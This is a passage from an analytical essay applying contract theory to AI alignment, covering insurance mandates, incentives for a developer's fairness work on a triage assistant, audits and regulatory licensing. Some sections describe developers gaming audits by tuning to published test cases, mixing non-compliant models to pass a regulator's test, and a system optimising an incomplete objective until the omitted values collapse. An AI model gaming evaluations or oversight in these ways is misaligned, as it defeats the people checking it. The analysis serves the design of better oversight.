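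Trout puts more weight on other reasons why developers take too little care, including the race for market share, the fact that safety research also benefits competitors, and founders' overconfidence. Insurers could correct some of these problems even at companies that can pay.

As of 2025, ordinary insurance policies probably covered most small losses from AI, though more insurers were adding AI exclusions. Catastrophes were largely uninsured, because policies exclude events such as critical infrastructure failures and cap the payout on each claim. Trout therefore compares two ways to make insurance compulsory.

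| | The mandate Trout rejects | The mandate Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their systems | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophic risks, without the usual exclusions |
| Cover required | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Almost anyone, including the developer's own subsidiary | Highly rated insurers, but no subsidiary that insures only its parent |
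| Likely response of insurers | Sell cheap cover and wait for claims | Build a specialised insurer that studies the risk in advance |

Insurers would be unlikely to offer $2 billion of cover by themselves. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums to be about 6–10% of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and supply to run short well before $2 billion. The proposal is therefore for governments to encourage AI companies to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the companies don't.

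The mandate's weak point follows from Shavell's model. If a company could pay $2 billion itself, the mandate adds little to what victims can collect and spares the company a loss it would otherwise have borne. Whether care improves then depends almost entirely on how well the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones. Trout admits that this will be hard while nearly all the experts work at the AI companies, and suggests that the companies lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done.

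The recommended mandate would not apply to a start-up that sells triage software. Its failures would mostly be small accidents that harm customers, and Trout expects insurers to make little difference to those. A hospital can still require the start-up to carry liability insurance. This protects the hospital's money, but it encourages alignment effort only if the insurer lowers premiums for developers who run tests such as the gender swap and fix the problems they find.

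## When the user's benefits do not reflect ethical effort

Every contract so far that tied pay to benefits relied on the assumption that high alignment effort makes good results for the hospital more likely (the stochastic dominance condition). Yoo and Giannetti don't argue for this assumption. It is plausible for some ethical effort, since an assistant that overlooks heart attacks is bad for both patients and the hospital. But other ethical effort protects only people outside the contract, and some of it costs the buyer money.

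### Effort that protects only outsiders

Suppose that making the assistant treat men and women alike has no effect on anything the hospital measures. Levin and colleagues measured revenue, visits and length of stay, and an assistant could do well on all three while rating women as less urgent than men with the same symptoms. The hospital then has a 0.8 chance of benefits of 300 whatever the developer does. Suppose also that low effort causes expected harm of 80 to patients, none of which appears in the hospital's accounts. High effort still costs 36, but it is well worth making, because expected benefits minus effort cost and harm are 260 − 36 = 224 with high effort and 260 − 80 = 180 with low effort.

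No contract on the benefits can bring high effort about. For the risk-neutral developer the incentive constraint becomes

0.8wH + 0.2wL − 36 ≥ 0.8wH + 0.2wL,

which would require −36 to be at least zero. A larger bonus adds the same amount to both sides. The argument doesn't depend on the developer's attitude to risk or on the number of possible results. If f(π|e1) = f(π|e2) for every π, any pay scheme w(π) is worth the same to the developer under both efforts, and low effort is always less of a burden by g(e1) − g(e2). The likelihood ratio is 1 for every result, so the benefits contain no evidence about effort at all.

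The conclusion of Proposition 2 still holds. The hospital can sell the benefits to the risk-neutral developer for 260 − 64 = 196, and the developer then makes a low effort. The hospital would get the same 196 if it could observe effort, because it would pay a flat 64 for low effort. The contract is therefore first-best for the hospital and the developer, but the patients still bear the 80.

Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals that take into account everyone it affects. Social alignment therefore includes externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and receive no compensation. The paper's examples include surveillance and unfair discrimination against job or loan applicants. Social alignment requires weighing externalities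 properly, not eliminating them. Some are positive, as when a research tool benefits far more people than those who pay for it.

In these terms, Yoo and Giannetti's contract buys direct alignment. They suggest future research on multiple principals, and patients would be an obvious candidate for an additional principal.

### Effort that lowers the user's benefits

Ethical effort can also make the product slightly worse for the buyer. In Young and Matthews's tests, removing patients' details made one model fairer but slightly lowered its agreement with human triage scores. A hospital that measured its benefits by how closely the model agreed with its own nurses would record this change as a small loss.

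Suppose the chance of 300 is 0.7 under high effort and 0.8 under low effort, and the expected harm under low effort is still 80. Expected benefits are now 240 under high effort and 260 under low, but high effort is still better overall, at 240 − 36 = 204 against 260 − 80 = 180.

A bonus b for the good result now discourages high effort. The developer expects 0.7b − 36 from the bonus with high effort and 0.8b with low effort, so low effort is better for the developer by 36 + 0.1b. This difference is 36 with no bonus and 45 with a bonus of 90, the smallest that worked in the original example.

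Unlike in the previous case, the benefits provide evidence about effort. The good result (benefits of 300) is 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 times as likely under low effort as under high effort, while the bad result (benefits of 100) is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 times as likely, so the good result is evidence of low effort. In principle, the hospital could use this by paying more after the bad result. The difference in pay would have to be at least 36/0.1 = 360, and the cheapest such contract pays the developer 352 after the bad result and charges the developer 8 after the good one. Its average cost is 0.3 × 352 − 0.7 × 8 = 100, the same as a flat fee when effort is observable.

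Nobody would sign this contract in practice, because a developer who can secretly make the assistant fail would do so, skip the ethical work and collect 352. If the developer can always do this at no cost, paying less for higher benefits serves no purpose, and no contract based on the benefits can produce high effort.

### Two faults with different remedies

In that example, benefits are a misleading signal, so a bonus on them rewards the wrong effort. The hospital, which is the principal, also doesn't want high effort. It would net 240 − 100 = 140 from high effort and 260 − 64 = 196 from low effort, so it would ask for the low alignment level even if it could observe and enforce the level.

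| | Effort protects only outsiders | Effort lowers the user's benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 300, high effort | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Chance of 300, low effort | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Benefits minus effort cost and harm, high effort | 224 | 204 |
| Benefits minus effort cost and harm, low effort | 180 | 180 |
| Hospital nets from observable high effort | 160 | 140 |
| Hospital nets from observable low effort | 196 | 196 |
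| Effect of a bonus b on the developer's gain from low effort | None | Rises by 0.1b |

Korinek and Balwit describe a developer called Mark, whose recommendation system maximises engagement on a social network but also increases political polarisation. In one version, Mark is dismayed when he finds out. He had specified his goal too narrowly, which they class as a failure of direct alignment. In the other version, he finds out and changes nothing, which is a failure of social alignment. The system behaves identically in both versions, but better measurement would help only in the first.

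A hospital that cares about its patients is in the first position. If it counts the harm of 80 as its own loss, it values low effort at 196 − 80 = 116 and prefers high effort in both columns of the table. It can write high effort into the contract if effort is verifiable, but not if effort is hidden, because caring about patients does not improve the signal.

An indifferent hospital needs a reason to care, such as having to pay for the harm. A charge of 80 would make it want high effort, but if the developer's pay still depended only on the old measure of benefits, a bonus would still push the developer toward low effort. The developer's pay has to depend on the benefits minus the charge. If the developer bought the benefits together with the bill for the harm, it would expect 204 from high effort and 180 from low effort, before paying the purchase price, and would choose high effort. This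 fixes both problems, provided that someone outside the contract, such as a regulator, can measure the harm and the developer can afford the bill.

### Dividing effort between usefulness and ethics

A hospital that wants ethical effort can get less of it by paying for results. In the model, effort is a single quantity, but a real developer divides time between making the assistant useful and making it fair. If the benefits mostly reflect usefulness, a bonus based on them makes fairness work less attractive by comparison.

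*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how to pay an agent in this situation. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, and the principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The paper illustrates the problem with teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that teachers will concentrate on the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

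Call the measured task usefulness (task 1) and the unmeasured one ethics (task 2). Let B1 and B2 be the value to the principal of a little more of each, and let C11, C22 and C12 be the second derivatives of the agent's cost. C12 is the important one. It is positive if work on one task makes the other more of a burden, as when both compete for the same engineers. With risk aversion r and measurement noise σ², the best rate is

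α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)].

The denominator is the usual adjustment for risk, and it equals 1 if the agent is risk-neutral. The numerator is new, and it subtracts the value of the ethics work the principal loses, because each extra unit of usefulness work displaces C12/C22 units of ethics work. If usefulness is worth 10 a unit, ethics is worth 8, and each extra unit of usefulness displaces half a unit of ethics, a risk-neutral developer should get 10 − 4 = 6 per unit instead of 10. If ethics is worth 20 a unit, the best rate is 10 − 10 = 0.

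When C12 is negative, each kind of work makes the other easier, and the rate should go up. This could be true of some alignment work. An engineer who builds good test cases for gender bias will probably find ordinary errors with them too. So it matters a great deal whether fairness and usefulness compete for the developer's time or draw on the same work, and the answer will differ between products.

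Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case, in which any incentive pay does harm. The agent will work up to a certain amount for a flat wage and doesn't care how that time is divided between tasks, but the job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets no attention. Suppose the developer's engineers will put in ten weeks for a flat fee, and the assistant is worth 4 × (weeks on usefulness) × (weeks on ethics). The hospital asks for five weeks on each and gets 100. If it adds even a small bonus for measured usefulness, the engineers spend all their time on usefulness and the assistant is worth nothing. A flat fee is therefore the best linear contract, even if the developer is risk-neutral.

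In the earlier sections, the solution for a risk-neutral developer was to sell it the benefits. Here, the hospital cannot sell all the benefits because nobody can measure everything it values.

However, a flat fee gets only the work the developer would do without an incentive. In the running example, all effort is a burden, so a flat fee leads to low effort on everything. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for flat pay therefore applies to developers whose staff take some pride in fairness work, or at least don't mind doing it when asked. If a developer would do no fairness work under a flat fee, weakening the incentive reduces usefulness without improving ethics.

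The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite concerns ordinary businesses. When individual sales were hard to measure, makers of electronic components were more likely to employ their own sales staff, who usually have weaker incentives than independent representatives. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentives. Homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, but commercial clients, who can specify quality more precisely, often do. These patterns fit the theory but could have other causes. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify a deadline clause.

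Another of their remedies is for the principal to group tasks by how easy they are to measure, give each group to a different agent, and offer strong incentives only for the measurable group. The hospital could pay the developer for performance and pay another firm a flat fee to find and repair unfair ratings. This would work better if fairness were a separate component of the software. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask result to AI and point out that the parts of a task may not be modular, so nobody can optimise them one at a time. With triage, a change to the prompt can affect both fairness and accuracy, so either firm could undo the other's work.

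### Precise measures that point the wrong way

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) separates measurement error and the multitask problem, two easily confused problems, by describing a performance measure in terms of risk and distortion. Risk is the random variation that the measure adds to pay. Distortion is the mismatch between the mix of work the measure rewards and the mix the principal values. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss an earlier analysis by Baker, from 1992, which found that imperfect measures of an agent's contribution lead the agent to misallocate effort, and that the best incentives are weaker as a result.

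An example without risk shows the effect of distortion. Suppose a unit of usefulness is worth 3 to the hospital and a unit of ethics is worth 4. The developer's cost is half the sum of the squares of its two efforts, so the tasks don't compete. The hospital pays a rate b for each unit of a measured score. A developer who gains 5b from each unit of usefulness will then supply 5b units of it, and the same rule applies to ethics.

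| Score for a unit of usefulness | Score for a unit of ethics | Best rate b | Joint gain, after effort costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.96 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

All four measures are free of noise and respond equally strongly to effort overall. The second gives usefulness too much weight and ethics too little, yet it achieves 92% of the possible gain. The third gives ethics no weight and achieves 36%. With the fourth, the hospital can do no better than a flat fee. At a rate of 1, the developer would supply 4 units of usefulness and −3 units of ethics, which means it would work to make the system less ethical. The hospital would gain 12 from the added usefulness and lose 12 from the reduced ethics, and the effort would cost 12.5.

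Unlike noise, distortion causes losses even when the developer is risk-neutral. So a crude score that includes fairness may be better for ethical alignment than a very accurate count of patients seen per hour.

### Optimising an incomplete objective

The same problem arises between the developer and the AI system. A developer whose pay depends on the hospital's benefits may well train the system to maximise those benefits, and the system will pursue that objective without a human engineer's reluctance or professional pride.

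Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent the robot from increasing all of them indefinitely. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because the robot can raise its score by taking resources from any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum.

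Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The system starts with 1 unit of each included attribute and 7 of each omitted one, for a true value of 16. As it moves resources towards revenue and engagement, true value rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The system's own score is only 10 at that point and can still increase, so it keeps moving resources. If the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero, it stops with a score and a true value of 14.1 each, which is below the starting true value of 16.

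This pattern makes the problem hard to notice in a trial. An incomplete objective can produce real improvements for a while, and a hospital that tested the assistant during that period would conclude that its measure was good.

The second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns help to create this situation, because the attributes in the objective become worth less and less as the robot adds to them.

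The theorem concerns endless optimisation of a fixed objective. A triage assistant has limited control over the hospital, and its developer has limited resources, so the result is better treated as a warning about the direction of the effect than as a forecast. One possible remedy is for the robot to hold the unmentioned attributes constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain, although it is difficult to protect attributes that nobody has listed. Another is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at the current margin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that these revisions lead to improvement as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the person revises the objective. The improvement is guaranteed only up to the point where the most important omitted attribute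 matters as much as those included.

For a contract, this suggests that the hospital should change the performance measure regularly, adding whatever the developer seems to be neglecting. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting a system's power to optimise. Holmstrom and Milgrom's muted incentives apply much the same idea to people, since both give up some of the score on what the measure includes to protect what it leaves out.

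### Customer-service agents that charge per resolved query

Some AI vendors already charge by results. Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers queries from its clients' customers. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, as of September 2026 a client pays $49 a month, which covers 50 resolutions, and $0.99 for each further outcome. In the model's terms, the client is the principal, Intercom is the agent, and the people asking for help are outside the contract.

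In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom employee explains that charging for outcomes "aligns our pricing with our users' success", because clients can review what Fin resolved and judge its value. A flat subscription would give Intercom less reason to improve Fin. This is a good argument for a bonus when the goal is ordinary usefulness.

Intercom counts a query as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer confirms that it helped, for instance by typing "Ok thanks", or leaves without asking for more help. It assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence. Intercom therefore bills for a customer who finds the answer useless and gives up, as its own FAQ acknowledges.

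| What happens in the conversation | Does the client pay $0.99? |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | Yes |
| The customer leaves after an answer and stays silent for 24 hours | Yes |
| The customer is frustrated by the answer and leaves without asking for help | Yes |
| Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person | No |
| The customer asks for a person | No |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply | No |
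| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom deducts the charge |
| Fin hands over to a person because the client's procedure tells it to | Yes |

Several of these rules limit the distortion. The deduction for returning customers penalises answers that fail quickly, and Intercom advises clients to set rules that pass frustrated customers to a person. The company still has an incentive to exhaust people, though nothing in the terms suggests that it designs Fin to do so. If 100 more customers a month gave up instead of asking for a person, a client already past its included resolutions would pay $99 more.

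The count can miss ethical failures in each of the ways described above. Suppose Fin gives a customer false advice about a product, and the customer believes it and passes it on to a neighbour, who gets hurt. The query counts as resolved, as it would have with good advice. Making it harder to reach a person is closer to the second case, since it can raise the number of resolutions while making the service worse. If Fin gives better answers to people who write fluent English, engineers who could correct this may find that working on more common queries adds more to the count.

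The client doesn't always want the harm corrected either. If Fin wrongly tells a customer they aren't entitled to a refund and the customer gives up, Intercom earns $0.99 and the client keeps the money it owed the customer. A more accurate count of resolutions would remove Intercom's reward for the mistake, but it wouldn't give the client a reason to complain.

Fin's prices for sales conversations create a more direct incentive to approve prospects. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin classifies a prospective buyer as meeting the client's criteria and $0.99 when Fin classifies the buyer as not meeting them, so each approval earns Intercom $9 more than a rejection. But the client's sales staff waste time on bad prospects, which gives the client a reason to check Fin's decisions and an easy way to do so.

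### When users share the harm

That last example is the best defence of Yoo and Giannetti's assumption. Users often suffer from a system's unethical behaviour or lose customers because of it, and then their benefits contain information about ethical effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss Google's photo software, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They think this probably hurt the company's publicity, advertising and recruitment, among other things, because it offended values that many people share. Even a company that cared only about profit would have had a reason to prevent it.

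They connect this to selling the firm to the agent, as in Proposition 2. The long-run value of the business includes more of the consequences of bad behaviour than a narrow measure such as clicks, which leaves out most of them. A developer that had bought the whole stream of benefits for several years would lose money when users left in disgust. The same holds for Fin, since a client whose customers leave because of bad service is likely to cancel.

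The running example shows how much of the harm has to come back to the user for the developer to choose high effort. Suppose a risk-neutral developer buys the hospital's benefits, and let s be the share of the expected harm of 80 that eventually reduces them. If effort otherwise makes no difference to the hospital, the developer chooses high effort when 80s is at least 36, so s must be at least 0.45. If high effort also lowers the hospital's other benefits by 20, as in the second case, 80s must be at least 56, so s must be at least 0.7. When s is between 0.25 and 0.7 in that case, high effort raises the hospital's expected benefits, as Yoo and Giannetti assume, but by less than it costs the developer.

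The share is likely to be high for harms that are easy to see and to trace to the product. If a hospital's assistant sends home a man who is having a heart attack, the hospital can expect a lawsuit and bad publicity. The share is likely to be low for the kind of bias that Young and Matthews measured. A woman who waits an extra hour because the assistant rated her as less urgent doesn't know how it would have rated a man with the same symptoms, so she has no reason to complain about the software or to choose another hospital.

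## Adding audits and evaluations to the benefit signal

An auditor who runs the gender-swap test can look directly for bias that hardly affects the hospital's benefits. Audits and evaluations are noisy evidence of effort, since a careful developer can fail them and a careless one can pass. Their value depends on how much they add to the evidence from the benefits and how easily a careless developer can pass them.

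### When a further signal is worth using

Suppose the hospital can see and prove both the benefits π and a further signal y, such as the result of an audit. The cheapest contract for high effort follows the same rule as before, with the joint density of the two signals in place of the density of benefits:

1/v′(w(π, y)) = γ + μ[1 − f(π, y|e2)/f(π, y|e1)].

Pay should therefore depend on y if, for a given π, the likelihood ratio changes with y. This is Holmstrom's (1979) informativeness principle. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb report that economists regard it as perhaps the most robust result in the theory of moral hazard.

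Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) state the condition statistically. The further signal y has no value if and only if π is a sufficient statistic for both signals, meaning that y adds no information about effort once π is known. The joint density then factors into f(π|e) × h(y|π). Because h(y|π) does not depend on effort, it cancels from the likelihood ratio, and the contract does not depend on y.

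A signal can look informative and still fail this condition. Suppose an auditor reads only the hospital's records and never examines the triage assistant. The auditor passes the developer 95% of the time when benefits are 300 and 20% of the time when they are 100. The developer then passes with probability 0.8 after high effort and 0.5 after low effort. But the hospital already knows the benefits, so the auditor's verdict gives it no further information about effort.

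Evidence about luck can help the hospital interpret the benefits even if it contains no evidence about effort. Suppose that one year in ten a surge of patients reduces benefits to 100 whatever the developer does, and that the overall chances of 0.8 and 0.4 already include those years. If payment can depend on whether a surge occurred, the developer no longer bears that part of the risk, and a bad result in a normal year becomes stronger evidence of low effort, with a likelihood ratio of 5 instead of 3. The risk premium for the risk-averse developer falls from 4 to about 2.2.

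The usual proof of the informativeness principle relies on the first-order approach, which checks only that the developer would not gain from a small change in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that, with more than two effort levels, the principle may fail when this approach is invalid. Such failures are rare because they require the multipliers on all the binding constraints to be exactly equal. The problem does not arise here because there are only two effort levels, and so only one incentive constraint.

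### What an audit saves

Suppose an independent auditor also examines the triage assistant. The developer passes with probability 0.9 after high effort and 0.3 after low effort, and for a given effort level the audit result is independent of the benefits. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for a pass and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for a fail.

For the risk-averse developer in the running example, the premium is 4/Var(L), where L is the likelihood ratio. The audit alone gives Var(L) = 0.6²/(0.9 × 0.1) = 4. The likelihood ratio for the two signals together is the product of their separate ratios. Each ratio averages 1 under high effort, so 1 + Var(L) for the pair is the product of the values for the benefit signal and the audit, (1 + 1)(1 + 4) = 10, and the variance is 9.

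| What pay depends on | Var(L) | Risk premium | Hospital nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits alone | 1 | 4 | 156 |
| Audit alone | 4 | 1 | 159 |
| Both | 9 | 0.44 | 159.56 |

Adding the audit to the benefits saves the hospital 3.56, which is the most it should pay for the audit. The cheapest contract that uses both signals looks like this:

| Benefits | Audit | Chance, high effort | Chance, low effort | Likelihood ratio | Pay |
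|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Pass | 72% | 12% | 0.17 | 103.7 |
| 300 | Fail | 8% | 28% | 3.5 | 89.2 |
| 100 | Pass | 18% | 18% | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | Fail | 2% | 42% | 21 | 30.9 |

A developer with bad benefits and a passed audit gets 100, the same as the fixed fee for verified effort, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. It earns more than a developer with good benefits and a failed audit, since the audit is the better evidence of effort. Pay falls sharply only when the benefits are bad and the audit fails, which happens to a careful developer 2% of the time.

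If the amounts are in thousands of dollars, $3,560 would not buy much of an auditor's time. The hospital can get nearly all of the saving by ordering an audit only after a bad result. It then pays the developer about 102.5 after a good result, 100 after a bad result and a passed audit, and 26 after a bad result and a failed audit. The premium is 0.49, slightly more than the 0.44 when the hospital audits every time. But the hospital now audits a careful developer only one time in five, so it can afford up to about $17,500 per audit.

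An audit can also change which level of effort the hospital pays for. When low effort brought the good result with probability 0.6 and payment depended on benefits alone, the premium was 16 and the hospital chose low effort. The audit lowers the premium to 0.76. High effort then nets the hospital 159.2, compared with 156 for low effort, so it switches back to high effort. The hospital gains only 3.2 from the audit, though the switch may be worth much more to patients.

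### Which developers to audit, and when

The hospital gains nothing from an audit if the developer is risk-neutral and can pay what it owes after a bad result. Harris and Raviv prove more generally that monitoring a risk-neutral agent's action brings no gain. In the running example, the hospital already nets 160 without an audit, as much as it would if it could see the effort. The hospital also gains little from auditing a risk-averse developer with other wealth of 900, because an audit can save it at most the developer's premium of 0.33.

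That conclusion holds only if the benefits reflect what the principal cares about. Where careful work protected only patients, a contract on the audit can bring about high effort, though no contract on the benefits could. The risk-neutral developer needs a bonus of 36/0.6 = 60 for passing, so the hospital pays 106 after a pass and 46 after a fail, an average of 100. A hospital that counts the expected harm of 80 as its own loss then nets 160 instead of 116, so the audit is worth 44 to it, far more than the audit saved by reducing a risk premium. A hospital indifferent to the harm still has no use for the audit, because it would net 196 from low effort.

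Audits are also valuable when the developer has no money to lose. With a reservation utility of zero and a floor on pay at zero, the hospital had to pay 90 after a good result, and the developer kept a rent of 36. If the hospital pays only when benefits are good and the developer also passes the audit, the minimum bonus is

36/(0.72 − 0.12) = 60.

Expected pay falls from 72 to 43.2 and the rent from 36 to 7.2, so the hospital gains 28.8.

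The hospital should audit this developer only after good results. After a bad result, the developer already gets nothing and the hospital cannot take any more from it, so an audit would be wasted even though its result contains evidence about effort. For the risk-averse developer, by contrast, nearly all the value came from audits after bad results.

The best level of strictness also depends on the developer. A stricter audit that developers pass with probability 0.7 after high effort and 0.1 after low effort keeps the original audit's gap of 0.6 between the two probabilities. Used together with the benefits, it raises the risk-averse developer's premium from 0.44 to 0.90, because careful developers fail it more often. But it cuts the penniless developer's rent from 7.2 to 2.8, because a careless developer rarely passes by luck.

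### Preparing for the audit

So far, a careless developer has passed the audit only by luck. Suppose instead that it can prepare for the audit without doing the underlying work, for instance by tuning the assistant to the auditor's published test cases, and then passes with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is now 0.89 for a pass and 2 for a fail. The variance for both signals together falls from 9 to 1.22, and the premium rises from 0.44 to 3.27. The audit is now worth only 0.73, about a fifth of its earlier value.

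Paying on this audit alone cannot make high effort worthwhile for the hospital. High effort raises the chance of a pass by only 0.1, so the risk-averse developer needs a gap of 2/0.1 = 20 units of utility between a pass and a fail. Its utility from pay cannot fall below zero, so the hospital would have to pay at least 400 for a pass, which is more than the assistant can bring in even after a good result.

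The hospital does much worse if it doesn't know about the preparation. It then offers the contract in the table above, expecting high effort. Under that contract, the developer gets an average utility of 9.48 from making a low effort and preparing for the audit, compared with 8 from making a high effort, so it chooses low effort and prepares. The hospital pays about 92 for an assistant with expected benefits of 180 and nets 88. It would have netted 156 by ignoring the audit and paying on the benefits alone. By trusting the audit it loses about 68, far more than a sound audit could have saved.

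Preparing for the test also lowers the developer's utility, which these figures leave out. The original contract still works if preparation lowers it by at least 1.48 units, about three-quarters as much as high effort does. An auditor can make preparation harder by using new test cases each time, and would solve the problem if the test were so varied that the easiest way to prepare was to fix the assistant.

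An auditor also has to decide what to look at. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) model a principal who can see only a simplified description of an agent's prediction algorithm. Many explanation tools try to preserve as much information as possible about an algorithm's average behaviour. Blattner and her co-authors show that this is generally inefficient, because the resulting description mostly covers behaviour on which the principal and agent already agree. A better description focuses on the features where their interests diverge.

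This was tested on consumer loans. The lender builds a credit score from over 500 features and data on more than 200,000 borrowers, and the regulator wants similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants.

| What the regulator restricts | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 percentage points |
| The lender must use a simple, transparent model | 3.5 points |
| A complex model, judged by a general-purpose description | 0.9 points |
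| A complex model, judged by a description aimed at group differences | Close to zero |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting defaults. Requiring transparency was therefore worse for both sides than allowing a complex model and auditing the right part of it. Blattner and colleagues note that full transparency can still be better when the two sides' interests differ greatly. For the triage assistant, the results suggest that a hospital worried about gender bias should spend its audit budget on gender-swapped cases before general accuracy, since the hospital's benefits probably already contain some evidence about accuracy.

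### Fines in proportion to the violation

A regulator can take the hospital's place as principal. It does not buy the product, but it can test it and fine the developer. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study a company that wants an accurate model and two regulators, one for fairness and one for privacy. The fairness regulator announces the largest gap between groups that it will tolerate, γ, and measures the model's actual gap, γ̂. (This γ is a limit on unfairness, not the multiplier from the earlier sections.) The fine is

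C × max(0, γ̂ − γ),

so a compliant company pays nothing, and each further unit of violation costs C. The privacy regulator uses the same formula for the privacy budget, a measure of how much the model may reveal about any one person in its training data.

The scale C has to be large enough for the fine to cancel what the developer gains from the violation. If C is too small, the developer will pay the fine and continue the violation. If it is too large, developers may leave the market for fear of fines they cannot pay. For example, a gender swap changed Gemini-3-Flash's rating in 11.7% of pairs. Suppose the limit is 2% and the developer of a model with the same rate can save 36 by leaving it as it is. The violation is 9.7 percentage points, so C has to be at least 36/9.7, or about 3.7 per point. A regulator who thought the developer saved only 20 would set C at about 2.1 per point, and the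 developer would pay a fine of 20 and keep the other 16.

The regulator does not know how much the company gains. Yaghini and colleagues suggest that the regulator train models on its own data, measure how much accuracy falls with each improvement in fairness or privacy, and infer the company's trade-off from the results. If the fines are too low, the regulator raises them.

They simulated this with classifiers for images of faces. Without fines, the companies drifted from the announced limits and ended up violating at least one. In one run, the regulators began with a scale of 1 for both fines, and many companies exceeded the fairness limit by 6 percentage points. Raising both scales to 3 ended the fairness violations but led to larger privacy violations, which stopped when the privacy scale was raised to 4.5. So regulators who set their fines separately can push a company from one violation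 into another. In a different set of runs, very high privacy fines sometimes made privacy slightly worse.

The order of moves also mattered. When the company released a model before the regulators announced their limits, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher, but privacy was weaker, with a privacy budget 4 units higher. The fairness gap hardly changed.

All of this assumes that the regulator's data resemble the company's. In one simulation the two sides used different collections of face images and the regulators' limits still mostly held, but both collections were labelled faces for the same task. A regulator whose patient data differ from a developer's could set a limit that even a careful developer cannot meet without giving up a lot of accuracy. Yaghini and colleagues also warn that recommendations for one task may not carry over to another. They leave open which standards a regulator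 can enforce when there is a maximum fine, which is common when developers have limited assets. In the example above, a developer with only 20 to lose would never make the repair.

### Requirements that no outside test can enforce

Some requirements cannot be enforced from the outside, even with unlimited testing. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who can see only how a system behaves, partly because the model and its training are often protected as trade secrets. Each provider pays a fee C to enter the market and chooses a licence that sets how much it may earn, up to a cap R, based on test results. The regulator wants licences under which every compliant provider expects to earn more than the fee and no non-compliant provider does, so that non-compliant providers choose not to enter.

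Singh and colleagues prove that such licences exist if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each possible test result for a provider's system. The set is convex if any random mixture of non-compliant distributions is also non-compliant, and closed if it includes its own boundary.

To see why convexity matters, suppose the regulator requires a triage assistant to be right for more than 75% of men and more than 75% of women.

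| System | Right for men | Right for women | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 65% | No |
| Model B | 65% | 90% | No |
| A or B, chosen at random for each patient | 77.5% | 77.5% | Yes |

The provider has improved neither model, but the mixture meets the requirement. If a licence is unprofitable for both A and B, expected earnings from each are at most C. Expected earnings from the mixture are the average of the two, so they are also at most C. Any licence that rewards the mixture must therefore reward A or B too. The regulator also cannot help an honest provider whose single model is right for 77.5% of each group, because its test results look the same as the mixture's.

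The regulator can avoid this problem in two ways, each with a drawback. First, it can treat every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant. Suppose one non-compliant model is right for all men and 75% of women, and another is right for 75% of men and all women. An equal mixture of the two is right for 87.5% of each group, so the regulator would also have to exclude a single model that was right for 85% of both. Second, it can regulate the average accuracy across the two groups, which is enforceable. But if men and women are equally common among the patients, model A then passes with an average of 77.5%, although it is right for only 65% of women.

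The same difficulty affects checklists. Even if a regulator could enforce each item separately, the set of providers who fail at least one item is usually not convex. Limits on a simple average always work. The gender-swap test can be such a limit, because the share of pairs in which the swap changes the rating is an average over pairs. If two models both exceed the limit, choosing between them at random for each pair does not bring the share below the limit.

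### Licences as bets

When the requirement is an average, the licence can take the form of a bet. Let h be the result of one test and τ the average that a provider has to exceed. The provider's stake starts at C, and each test multiplies it by

1 + λ(h − τ),

where the provider chooses λ, the size of the bet. The stake can grow up to R. For a provider whose true average is τ or less, each multiplier averages at most 1, so it cannot expect to win back more than its fee.

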